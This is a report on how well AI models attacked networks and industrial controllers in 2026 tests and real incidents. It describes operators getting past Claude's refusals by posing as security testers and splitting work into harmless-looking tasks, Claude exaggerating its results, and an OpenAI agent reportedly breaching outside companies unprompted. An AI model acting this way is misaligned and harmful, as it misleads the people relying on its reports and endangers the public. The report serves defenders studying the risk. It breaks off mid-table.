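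The cost matters for the prediction of mass attacks. At $168 each, breaking into 1,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000, a small sum for a state or a successful criminal group. An attacker with enough accounts could run the attacks in parallel. But this estimate holds only if real networks are no harder to break into than the simulated one and the attacker can obtain a model that will carry out the attacks.

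### What the tests leave out

Zero Energy removes two of the main objections to The Last Ones, because it has working defenses and no planted route. It doesn't remove the objection that nobody was defending the network:

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately planted route | Yes | No |
| Automated defenses | No | Yes |
| Live defenders | No | No |
| Consequence of raising an alarm | None | Automatic blocking at most |

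A large company may have a security operations center, whose staff watch for alarms and respond to them. Zero Energy had none, and no person or AI system responded to incidents. If the software blocked an agent's suspicious move, the agent could try something else an hour later. In a real company, a defender might use that hour to disconnect the compromised computer and cancel any stolen passwords.

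*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study by Irregular, a company that tests AI models, reports that the model averaged 100% success on separate tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. This was an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model succeeded at evasion (avoiding detection) only 52% of the time, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. At that rate, an attack that required several hidden steps would very likely be discovered.

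The protection this gives depends on the target, because an alarm is useful only if someone sees it and knows what to do. A bank's security team has plenty of time to respond during a median run of 15.4 hours. At a small water utility, the same run could start after staff leave for the day and finish before they return, so a test without live defenders may be quite realistic there.

AISI also ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could make them do. OpenAI reports that, in tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also monitors accounts. An intrusion takes many requests, so refusals at this rate should interrupt most attempts to misuse the public model. Refusals don't protect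 against someone who steals the model or works for a developer with access to an unrestricted version.

Several other features made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. A router misconfiguration let the agent reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. The test is therefore weaker evidence about the entry stage of an intrusion than about later stages. A Windows feature that isolates login secrets was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The computers' software dated from before September 2026, so it lacked recent patches when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

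These problems may help explain an apparent conflict with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". A network can follow good practice in most respects and still not be fully hardened. Few real networks are fully hardened, and Irregular still judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

Other differences make real networks easier to attack. Zero Energy was small and new, with no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines. A real company usually has both, and its routers may well be misconfigured. Real companies also tend to manage logins and security with cloud services, which Zero Energy did not use, so the test can't show how an agent would perform against them. AISI also notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

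The tests leave out the beginning and end of an intrusion, so the strongest evidence is about the middle, when the attacker is moving through the network. In both ranges, AISI chose the target and connected the agent to the network. The agent did not have to decide which organization was worth attacking, fool an employee into letting it in, or stay hidden for months. In Zero Energy, the agent finished once it had obtained the administrator's password in the scrambled form that Windows stores. An attacker with that level of control could erase or lock the research computers, but would need other knowledge to damage a machine that those computers control.

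### How far behind are open-weight models?

A provider can refuse requests and close accounts only if it runs the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Defenders therefore have until open-weight models match today's best closed models to prepare.

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release at the end of that month. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with others on ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits rather than taking over a whole network.

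AISI made a broader estimate in the same month, using two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It paired each one with earlier closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as good at puzzles as Opus 4.6, from February, but on the ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

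They were also cheaper. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the failures are mostly bad luck, as many were for the Toronto worm, but not if the model keeps getting stuck at the same step. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or had trouble sustaining a long plan.

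Moonshot released a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the ranges include real-time antivirus software and patched machines. On one range, Kimi finished 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 finished 2, a difference too small to show that either model is better. Kimi refused no tasks, so the testers did not have to work around refusals.

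Kimi K3.1 Pro came about four months after Mythos 5, or five if one counts to the release of its weights, so AISI's range of 4 to 7 months still looks reasonable. Even with a lag this short, open-weight models can be much less capable. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model that is 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks only about 35% to 55% as long.

Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 solved Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra, the earliest model known to have solved it, came out in September 2026. If the same delay applies, an open-weight model will be able to solve it between January and April 2027. This projection is rough because it assumes that open-weight developers can match the latest jump as quickly as they matched earlier progress. AISI warned in July that its estimate could not show whether they would match even that spring's jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro's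 results suggest that they did, in about half a year.

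## Can AI systems attack industrial control equipment in tests?

In solving Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of a company's research computers. Similar control of a water utility's office network would give an attacker the billing records but wouldn't yet affect the pumps. To empty the town's water tower, the attacker would first have to reach the PLC, which may use a protocol that no office computer uses. They would then have to work out which of the many values in its memory control the pump. Finally, they would have to keep the water level falling even though the control loop is designed to raise it again.

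According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), plants are protected mainly by attackers' lack of knowledge about how to damage them, rather than by lack of access. If that is right, an AI agent could be excellent at breaking into office networks and still rarely damage a plant. In 2026, researchers tested this by asking models to plan attacks on industrial equipment and by letting them carry out attacks in laboratories. Both are easier than disrupting a running plant, which has staff and may have separate safety systems.

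### Planning an attack

Frenos, a cybersecurity company, ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models, according to Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*. They included 2,520 attempts to construct a complete attack plan. The models received information about possible targets and had to piece together the steps that would achieve a given objective. Their success rates varied widely:

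| Models | Successful attack plans |
|---|---|
| The best three | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made about 250, enough to rule out luck as the cause of the larger differences. It is still odd that one frontier model succeeded half as often as an open-weight model. Some models may have refused to help, or the test software may have suited some better than others. Outsiders can't check these explanations because Frenos did not name the models. Its co-founder Harry Thomas said the researchers used a fairly simple setup and that better tools could have improved the results.

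Frenos also has a commercial interest in alarming results. It sells a platform that simulates attacks on industrial networks (CIO Influence, *Frenos Launches Industry's First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*). But it published low scores for several models, which makes the 90% figure somewhat easier to believe.

A more serious limitation is that the models only wrote plans. A plan may assume that a password works or that a pump will respond to a command, and the attacker can only find out by trying. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a report with the same limitation. The report found that Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking PLCs used by water utilities and other industries. Such help makes expertise easier to obtain, but someone still has to carry out the strategy.

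Academic work supports the finding that models know a lot about industrial systems. *CritBench* (2026) tested five models on 81 tasks about digital substations, the parts of a power grid where networked devices control the switching equipment. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 86.4%, according to a summary by OwnYourAI. Only 21 of the tasks required the model to act on a simulated device, while the other 60 involved reading configuration files or recorded network traffic. A model could score 86.4% by solving all 60 reading tasks and only 10 of the other 21. The tasks that involved manipulating the physical process were among the hardest. The overall score is therefore better evidence that GPT-5.1 understood substations than that it could attack one.

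AI systems did well at industrial hacking puzzles in 2025. Alias Robotics' *Inside the Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the company's own AI software finished in the top ten of a contest for human experts and researchers.

### Reaching the controllers

In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on a network with industrial equipment. AISI said this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology, because it had got stuck in the IT sections of the network. In May, AISI confirmed that a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so.

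In the successful attempts, a model got through both the IT and OT parts of the range without human help. Better IT skills alone could explain the change since April, because the earlier version had not reached the part that would have tested its OT skills. Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower had no defenders, and the agent started with access to the network.

Booz Allen, an American consulting company, tested AI models on physical equipment. The models met every objective in eight scenarios, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the laboratory, which imitated a manufacturing plant and had hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. As in a working factory, the network had several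 layers between the outside and the machinery. The models knew the boundaries of each part of the network but had no engineering documents or guidance about OT.

In one run, a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control network in just over 16 minutes. In the final test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. A safety rule required the models to wait for a person's approval before they did anything physical, so the attack was not fully autonomous, but the wait was not a sign that the models needed advice.

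Some other results are more informative than the result with the arm, because they show models working out what unfamiliar equipment did. One model noticed that a protective relay, a device that trips breakers when it senses an electrical fault, kept trying to connect to another machine that never responded. The model recognized that the relay was critical to safety and devised a way to pose as the missing machine. In the SCADA test, a model changed the wrong copy of the operators' display, saw that this had no effect, then found the right copy and took over the control-room screens.

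The same model found that one SCADA gateway had open connections to 14 OT devices, including every PLC it had identified. An intruder who controlled the gateway could send commands to all of them while making "the operator screens lie", a phrase from the model's output. Central control makes a plant easier to run, but in this case it also meant that an attacker could reach all 14 devices by breaking into one machine.

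The eight-out-of-eight result counts objectives achieved, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Firewalls and other defenses slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often found another route, but a real attacker who needed several tries would give defenders more warning.

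Most of the attacks used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so they didn't require finding new flaws. According to Pogorelec, a skilled engineer could have carried out the same attacks, but the work used to take several specialists and days of effort. A plant with strong passwords would probably have been harder to attack. But many small water utilities have the same basic weaknesses as the laboratory, and they can't assume an attacker will need days.

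Booz Allen has an even clearer commercial interest than Frenos. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 200 qualified OT security staff and more than 500 completed assessments. According to ExecutiveBiz, alongside another report in August 2026, the company introduced a product that lures attacking AI agents toward decoys and called for binding deadlines for infrastructure operators to prove they are ready for AI attacks. This commercial interest is a reason to distrust the choice of scenarios more than the observation that the arm moved, because a company can choose a network that is easy to attack but can't easily fake the basic finding for long.

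Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government laboratory, also used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, and that this saved them a lot of time. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in the result. Because experts ran the project, it is better evidence that AI speeds up experts than that it can replace them.

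### From access to physical effect

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied the last stage of an attack much more systematically. The researchers, most of them at Zhejiang University in China, connected four real PLCs from different manufacturers to computer simulations of four physical processes: filling a single tank, controlling a temperature, heating combined with mixing, and balancing the levels of four linked tanks. The PLCs received sensor readings from the simulations and sent back commands that changed them, which reproduced the control loop of a real plant without risking any equipment.

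Each agent started with a network connection to the PLC, as though the earlier part of the intrusion had succeeded. It received the PLC's address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and a limited set of readings. It had to work out the protocol and find the relevant values in the PLC, using up to 100 actions within an hour. A run counted as a success only if the process stayed in the harmful state for 30 seconds, which the researchers checked using independent recordings rather than the agent's account.

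Five models attempted every combination of PLC and process three times, which makes 240 runs. They succeeded in 75, or 31%. The table shows how far the runs got:

| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Identified the PLC's control service | 191 |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 |
| Changed any value in the PLC | 141 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Held the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
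| Held the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The agents failed to read the PLC's data in 98 runs, and 96 of those runs involved two of the four PLCs. The protocols seem to have caused much of the difficulty. In a separate experiment, all the agents got far enough to change a relevant value on a software-simulated PLC, which they reached through one common protocol. Agents that could read a real PLC could nearly always change it too, because the researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to changes.

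The other difficulty was controlling the process. In 62 runs, the agent changed a relevant value but could not keep the process in the harmful state for long enough. The control program kept counteracting the disturbance, and some goals required the agent to control two measurements at once. Once the agent had changed a relevant value, it succeeded in 25 of 34 runs with the single tank but only 11 of 33 with the four linked tanks. This is good evidence that access does not guarantee a physical effect. A test that ended when the PLC accepted a change would have counted 141 successes, almost twice the true number.

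The averages hide a large difference between the models, however:

| Model | Successful runs out of 48 |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |

GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 97 such runs. The physical process was hardly an obstacle for GPT 5.5, the best model. It learned much of what it needed during the attack by making small changes and watching the results, which weakens the argument that attackers lack the necessary knowledge. Zhou and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar protocols and scarce knowledge slow an agent down but don't provide lasting protection.

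The experiment made the process easier to understand than it would be in most real attacks. The agents received a description of it, and the researchers had confirmed in advance that every goal was achievable. Even the most complicated process had only four tanks. The bar for success was also low, because a tank that is too full for 30 seconds may cause no harm. GPT 5.5's results show that it could push a small, documented process in a chosen direction, but they are much weaker evidence that it could find the change that would wreck a refinery for which it had no description.

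In 90 matched pairs of runs, successes rose from 38 to 57 when the agents got a fuller view that included the state of the control loop instead of the usual limited readings. A real intruder might get a similarly full view from a SCADA system, which could provide both a way to send commands and the information needed to choose them. Zhou and colleagues recommend that access to detailed readings not automatically include permission to change anything.

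### How a running plant differs

The simulated processes had some protection against dangerous conditions, but it was often too narrow. In the single-tank process, for example, the agent had to keep the tank more than 85% full, but the protective program activated only at 90%. A safety system that reacts only to extreme values may not detect an attacker who stays just below them.

The protective program also ran on the PLC under attack. A plant with a separate safety system would be harder to damage, unless the attacker could reach that system too. But a safety system often protects people and machinery by stopping the process, so an attacker who wants to cut off a town's supply might be satisfied with a safe shutdown.

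*PLCBench* had no human operators, who might have noticed the problem and taken over by hand. In 40 of the 115 runs that reached a warning state, the agent never achieved its final goal, so a good alarm could sometimes give staff a chance to intervene. The researchers did not measure how quickly staff would have to react. False readings would make it harder for them to respond, a problem the Booz Allen model identified when it reached the SCADA gateway.

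Ordinary precautions can also stop an attack before a model reaches the industrial equipment, however good it is at manipulating it. When an attacker used Claude against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, the model identified the gateway to the control network but could not guess its password, according to Help Net Security.

In one way, real plants are more vulnerable than the tests suggest. Sabin notes that unexpected traffic or commands can disrupt industrial systems, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service. *PLCBench* limited how fast agents could send requests and told them to avoid broad, careless changes. A criminal's agent would have no such limits. It might stop a pump by accident while trying to find out what the pump did, and the accident wouldn't matter to an attacker who only wanted disruption.

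The variety of equipment still gives some protection against mass attacks, but less against better models. In 72 attempts, the three weakest models in *PLCBench* never read any data from two of the four PLCs. An attacker using one of them against many plants would probably fail wherever it met an unfamiliar controller. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with every PLC and every process. It came out in April 2026, so if open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, as AISI estimated, an equally capable one should have appeared between August and November. But the delay could differ for attacks on PLCs.

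## What have attackers done with AI so far?

Attackers have used AI to break into companies and governments, steal data and prepare attacks on industrial controllers. In the cases published by November 2026, no AI-driven attack is confirmed to have stopped a pump or cut off electricity. Attackers disrupted American water systems in July 2026, and a British power plant reportedly shut down for four days after a break-in, but nobody has published evidence that AI played a part in either case.

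Incidents show what attackers tried with the models they had at the time. GPT 5.5, which did best in the PLC tests under conditions that researchers chose, came out only in April 2026. The lack of damage before then is weak evidence about what attackers could do with it now.

### Break-ins carried out mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its programming agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

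The operators chose each target and entered it into a program that divided the attack into tasks for Claude. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for vulnerabilities and wrote exploits, then waited for a person to approve the attack. Once inside the network, Claude collected passwords, tested which machines they opened and searched databases for valuable information. People decided when it could use the stolen passwords and which data to take.

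Claude had been trained to refuse such work, but the operators got around this by claiming to work for security companies testing defenses and by giving the model small tasks that each looked harmless. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed their accounts and notified the affected organizations.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The estimate is based partly on the system's speed, which peaked at several operations per second, far more than a person could direct one by one. People did the rest, which included the most important decisions, so the campaign still needed them.

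The estimate does show how many attacks a few people could supervise. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. If each four-hour attack needs ten minutes of a person's attention, one operator could run 24 at once.

Claude's mistakes would reduce that number. It often exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check what it told them, and in November 2025 Anthropic still considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

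The campaign relied mostly on freely available security-testing tools. Most of what the attackers built themselves was software that connected these tools to the model. Other groups could imitate that software without discovering any new way to break into a computer.

The July 2026 campaign against governments and energy companies ran in 12 waves and used up to eight specialized AI agents, which divided the work in a similar way. CBINEWS reports that the attackers built their system from open-source agents and got in through government websites. They compromised the nuclear regulator, at least seven energy companies, and an IT supplier. The breach of the supplier may matter more than that of any single energy company.

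This is also the least well documented of the AI-driven campaigns. CBINEWS cites unnamed foreign media and does not identify the victims' countries, the attackers or the model behind the agents, so it is unclear whether an AI provider could have stopped the campaign by closing an account, or how often people had to step in. If the account is accurate, AI agents have already moved through the networks of several energy companies. However, an attacker with a stolen office password would still have to do much more to control a power station's equipment.

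### Google's patch-to-exploit system

Google's findings during 2026 showed AI doing more and more of attackers' work. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a later Google finding, in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud resource, then plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords, all in less than six hours.

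Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, reported that the activity of such agents had crossed "a significant threshold". The main evidence was a system that turned patches into exploits without human help. An attacker can find the weakness a patch fixes by comparing the code before and after the change. The system did this for popular web applications. When it found a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and launched it against live websites.

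YAC News' *AI now hacks on its own* (2026) reports that Google found the system on a server the operator had left exposed, along with stolen data and programs for guessing passwords and controlling hacked websites. The system used several commercial models and others that ran on local machines. The victims were mainly French media, entertainment and education sites.

Google has not identified the operator. Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* (2026) reports that a Russian comment in one of the system's files suggested a Russian speaker. This is weak evidence, since anyone can paste a Russian comment into a file.

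Attacks described as "autonomous" can still involve people. Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, quotes Google's claim that attackers now do this work "all without human involvement". But he also reports that the company placed the threat at "Stage 5", which it defines as AI carrying out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Both descriptions can be true if the first covers only the steps from reading a patch to launching an exploit. According to YAC News, a person built the system and chose its targets.

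Google did not report that the system attacked industrial equipment. Websites are easier to reach, because an attacker can usually connect to them directly from the internet. The method would still be dangerous for plants, because attackers who can write an exploit quickly have more time to use it before a plant installs the patch.

Attackers don't have to build such a system themselves. YAC News reports that on November 13 the FBI warned about an open-source AI tool made for authorized security testing. Criminals and state-aligned groups had used it against banks, a software supply chain and organizations in ten sectors. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The fastest run on AISI's simulated Zero Energy range took more than five hours, so at least some real networks seem easier to break into than that range.

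Google's researchers also found that today's agent-driven tools leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect. This fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was much better at breaking in than at avoiding detection. Defenders could lose this advantage as models improve, and it only helps organizations that look for the traces.

In most of these cases, it is hard to tell how much a person did. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined an attacker's May 2026 session with an AI agent and recovered no human instructions after the first task. This is consistent with the agent working alone, but the records may have been incomplete. The agent also only attempted exploitation.

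AI models under test in 2026 also entered real outside systems without being told to. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Agent Attack Hit Other Companies* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face tried to breach four other companies. Defenders therefore can't assume that every intrusion has a human attacker whom a government could deter or arrest.

### Attempts to reach industrial controllers

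The attack near Monterrey, Mexico, shows how an agent can turn an ordinary data theft into an attempt on a water supply. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* describes it as part of a campaign against nine Mexican federal, state and municipal agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker stole large amounts of government data and civilian records. Researchers at the security company Gambit Security later recovered many of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specializes in industrial security, to help analyze the intrusion at the water utility.

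Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports findings from more than 350 of these files. The attacker had entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and used Claude to explore it. OpenAI's GPT models analyzed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Claude also wrote a 17,000-line attack program and kept improving it after failures. Dragos concludes that AI reduced days or weeks of tool development to hours, although the techniques were already public.

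While exploring the network, Claude found a server that connected the office computers to industrial monitoring and control systems. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in this operational technology (OT) and little knowledge of it, but Claude identified the server as an important target. It found that a single password protected the server and studied the manufacturer's documentation. It then listed likely passwords, including defaults and others based on the victim, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had entered the OT network.

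In this attempt, AI supplied knowledge that attackers used to lack. A human data thief might have ignored the server, not knowing what it was. With an AI agent, any break-in at a utility's office could lead to an attempt on its controllers, even if the attacker came only for customer records.

The failure offers limited reassurance, because a single hard-to-guess password stopped the attack. The EPA has found utilities that never changed their default passwords, and the same attempt might have succeeded there. The attacker would still have had to work out how to disrupt the process, and the Monterrey evidence doesn't show whether the attacker could have done that.

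By August 2026, attackers were using AI to write tools to target the controllers themselves. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), by the NSA, CISA, FBI, Department of Energy (DOE) and EPA, reports that attackers searched for internet-reachable Siemens PLCs that ran outdated software or were poorly protected. They used AI to write scripts from public information about the PLCs' weaknesses, and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools.

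The main targets were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The affected products include safety controllers, so an attacker might be able to interfere with a plant's safety system as well as its ordinary controls.

A script of this kind differs from an AI agent because the model writes it beforehand, and it then follows fixed steps when someone runs it. So the agencies were describing people who used AI to make better tools faster, rather than AI attacking plants by itself. They said AI was "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time such tools require.

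The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and developing their abilities to cause disruption later. They named no attacker and reported no outages or damaged machines. They also did not explain how they knew AI had written the scripts, which makes the claim hard for outsiders to check.

It is unclear whether the attackers changed anything at a working plant. The agencies list writing data to PLCs among the attackers' techniques, possibly as a test or as preparation, but elsewhere they describe the attackers as reading data to prepare for "future write operations". The scripts could both read and change a PLC's memory, which makes them more dangerous than a search for exposed devices.

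Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, argued that the attackers had completed the first half of a disruptive operation and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The *PLCBench* results suggest that whether this is true depends on who or what carries out the second half, because GPT 5.5 did it easily in simple simulations while the weaker models usually failed.

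### Disruptions with no evidence of AI

The attacks on American water systems in July 2026 look more like the predicted mass attack than any of the AI-driven campaigns do. CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers targeted that month. Over 30 were in Minnesota, according to state officials cited by McLaughlin (2026) in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. Greig reports that at least 12 states were affected.

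TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that the attackers changed PLC passwords to lock out operators, and changed the devices' network addresses so that the control room could no longer reach them. Operators could neither monitor nor control the equipment. Some utilities had to run it by hand for an extended period, and some told customers to boil their water.

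The effects were limited. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that the attackers affected water pressure in some towns and that officials issued the boil-water notices as a precaution. Low pressure can let contaminated water seep into pipes, so officials may issue a notice without having found contamination. CISA's figure of 100 also counts systems that attackers targeted, so it is probably higher than the number they disrupted.

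On August 17, CBINEWS reported that there was no evidence of AI use in these attacks. Two days later, the agencies published their warning about AI-generated scripts, so the attackers may have used those scripts. The agencies mentioned wider attacks on PLCs but did not say that the July attackers had used the scripts. Sabin notes that the scripts target a type of device that was important in the water attacks, but Siemens controllers are common, and different attackers could easily choose the same product.

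The attackers would not have needed AI anyway to find the PLCs and change their passwords. According to CBINEWS, most of the victims were small community systems whose PLCs were directly reachable from the internet and had default or weak passwords. CBINEWS also quotes Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, who blamed 40 or 50 years of postponed maintenance and said the attackers had used flaws known for years.

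CISA did not name the attackers. TechRadar cites a report in The Register that an Iranian state-sponsored group was most likely responsible and might be testing methods for a larger campaign, but TechRadar calls this speculation. Still, Greig reports that federal agencies warned in July of Iran-affiliated hackers targeting PLCs from several manufacturers, and the war with Iran gave them a motive. An Iranian group is therefore the leading suspect, but the public evidence does not establish who carried out each attack.

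The British case is much less certain. Sabin relays a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a power plant, which led to a four-day shutdown around the time the American water attacks began. The incident did not affect the wider British power supply.

Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, told Sabin that nobody had disclosed what type of plant it was or which devices the attackers had reached. It is also unclear whether the attackers stopped the plant or the staff shut it down as a precaution. If the staff shut it down, the incident shows that a break-in can be costly, but not that the attackers could control the machinery. Sabin reports no evidence that the attackers used AI.

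Mueller had "medium confidence" that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. That is a reasonable expert guess, but both attributions remain uncertain.

The water attacks show that people can disrupt many small utilities within a month by exploiting basic weaknesses. AI can add little to an attack on a PLC with a default password. It could make more difference against the many utilities that have fixed such weaknesses but still can't defend themselves against a skilled intruder. The attacks also provide some evidence that manual operation works as a fallback, since the affected towns seem to have avoided a long loss of supply.

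### How reliable are the reports?

AI companies mainly see how people misuse their own products. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how Claude was used, but argued that other advanced models probably showed similar patterns. Google has a wider view because its findings also draw on its incident-response work for hacked organizations. Neither company can watch an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

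Investigators learned about several of these cases because the attackers were careless. One left a server exposed to the internet, and another left behind files that Gambit Security recovered. A more careful attacker might leave only the records on the victim's machines, which show what the intruder did but not whether a person or a model chose each step. Speed can suggest that a model was involved, but ordinary automated tools are fast too. The public cases probably overrepresent careless attackers and commercial models, and some attacks blamed on human hackers may have involved AI.

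Victims may stay silent for fear of lawsuits, lost customers or further attacks. Anthropic did not name the organizations that the Chinese group entered, and the operator of the British power plant remains unidentified. In their August warning, the American agencies encouraged organizations to report incidents and noted that some must inform the Department of Energy. Where reporting is voluntary, a lack of public cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. A small utility without security staff may also never learn that someone entered its network.

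Companies that report on these attacks also sell defenses, which gives them a commercial reason to emphasize the threat. Google announced its finding under the headline *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) and, in the same announcement, promoted a defense product that uses its Gemini models. Anthropic argued that the abilities attackers had misused were also a reason to use Claude for defense. Dragos, which sells monitoring products, concluded that plants need monitoring in addition to firewalls and patches.

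These interests don't make the facts false. Anthropic's disclosure brought it some favorable attention, but also revealed that its safeguards had failed against a state-sponsored group. Dragos wrote that public discussion had in some cases amplified "fear and hype", and that its investigations had not found attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. Dragos could have sold more by claiming the opposite, so its judgment is one of the more trustworthy available. But it dates from before the August warning and Google's November finding, so it doesn't rule out a later change.

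Mancini quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief analyst, as saying that the attacks exploited known, unfixed problems with greater speed and scale, and did not depend on "groundbreaking methods." Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, reached the same conclusion about the tool in the FBI's alert, according to YAC News. Several companies that profit from alarm agree that the techniques are familiar, and this deserves more weight than their predictions about the future.

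News coverage can exaggerate even when the original finding is careful. DiMolfetta (2026) is titled *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack*, but it summarizes research in which AI carried out "parts of intrusions", which is a narrower claim. Sabin's article has a headline about AI "supercharging" attacks on utilities, but the experts she interviewed said AI was not fundamentally changing how hackers break in.

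Proctor's remarks contain a similar exaggeration. The agencies had warned that plant owners who use outside contractors "may not realize" their PLCs are exposed. In Greig's account, this became an admission that most owners don't know.

Some reports are wrong. Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026) dates the Monterrey break-in to late 2024 and says Dragos blamed a specific group, which it names. Dragos dates the break-in to January 2026 and found no overlap with any group it tracks. Someone counting attacks from news reports could easily count this one twice.

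Attribution can remain disputed even after a government formally accuses someone. France blamed an Iranian military unit for an attack on supermarkets, but DomainTools, a security company, also discusses two Russian-aligned groups in connection with the attacks. For judging what AI can do, recovering the attackers' tools matters more than knowing their nationality.

Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that some security experts believe established security measures can largely control the danger from AI agents. The Monterrey case supports this view, since a good password stopped the attempt on the control network. But the July water attacks show that many utilities have not adopted even the oldest of these measures, which weakens the experts' argument.

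Together, the biases probably make AI-assisted break-ins look rarer than they are, and the ones that become public look more autonomous. The biases are less likely to hide a long regional blackout, because millions of people would notice it. But people couldn't tell from the outage alone whether AI had caused it, and successful preparation for a future attack might have no visible effect.

| Target and date | What AI did | What humans did | Known effect | Who reports it |
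|---|---|---|---|---|
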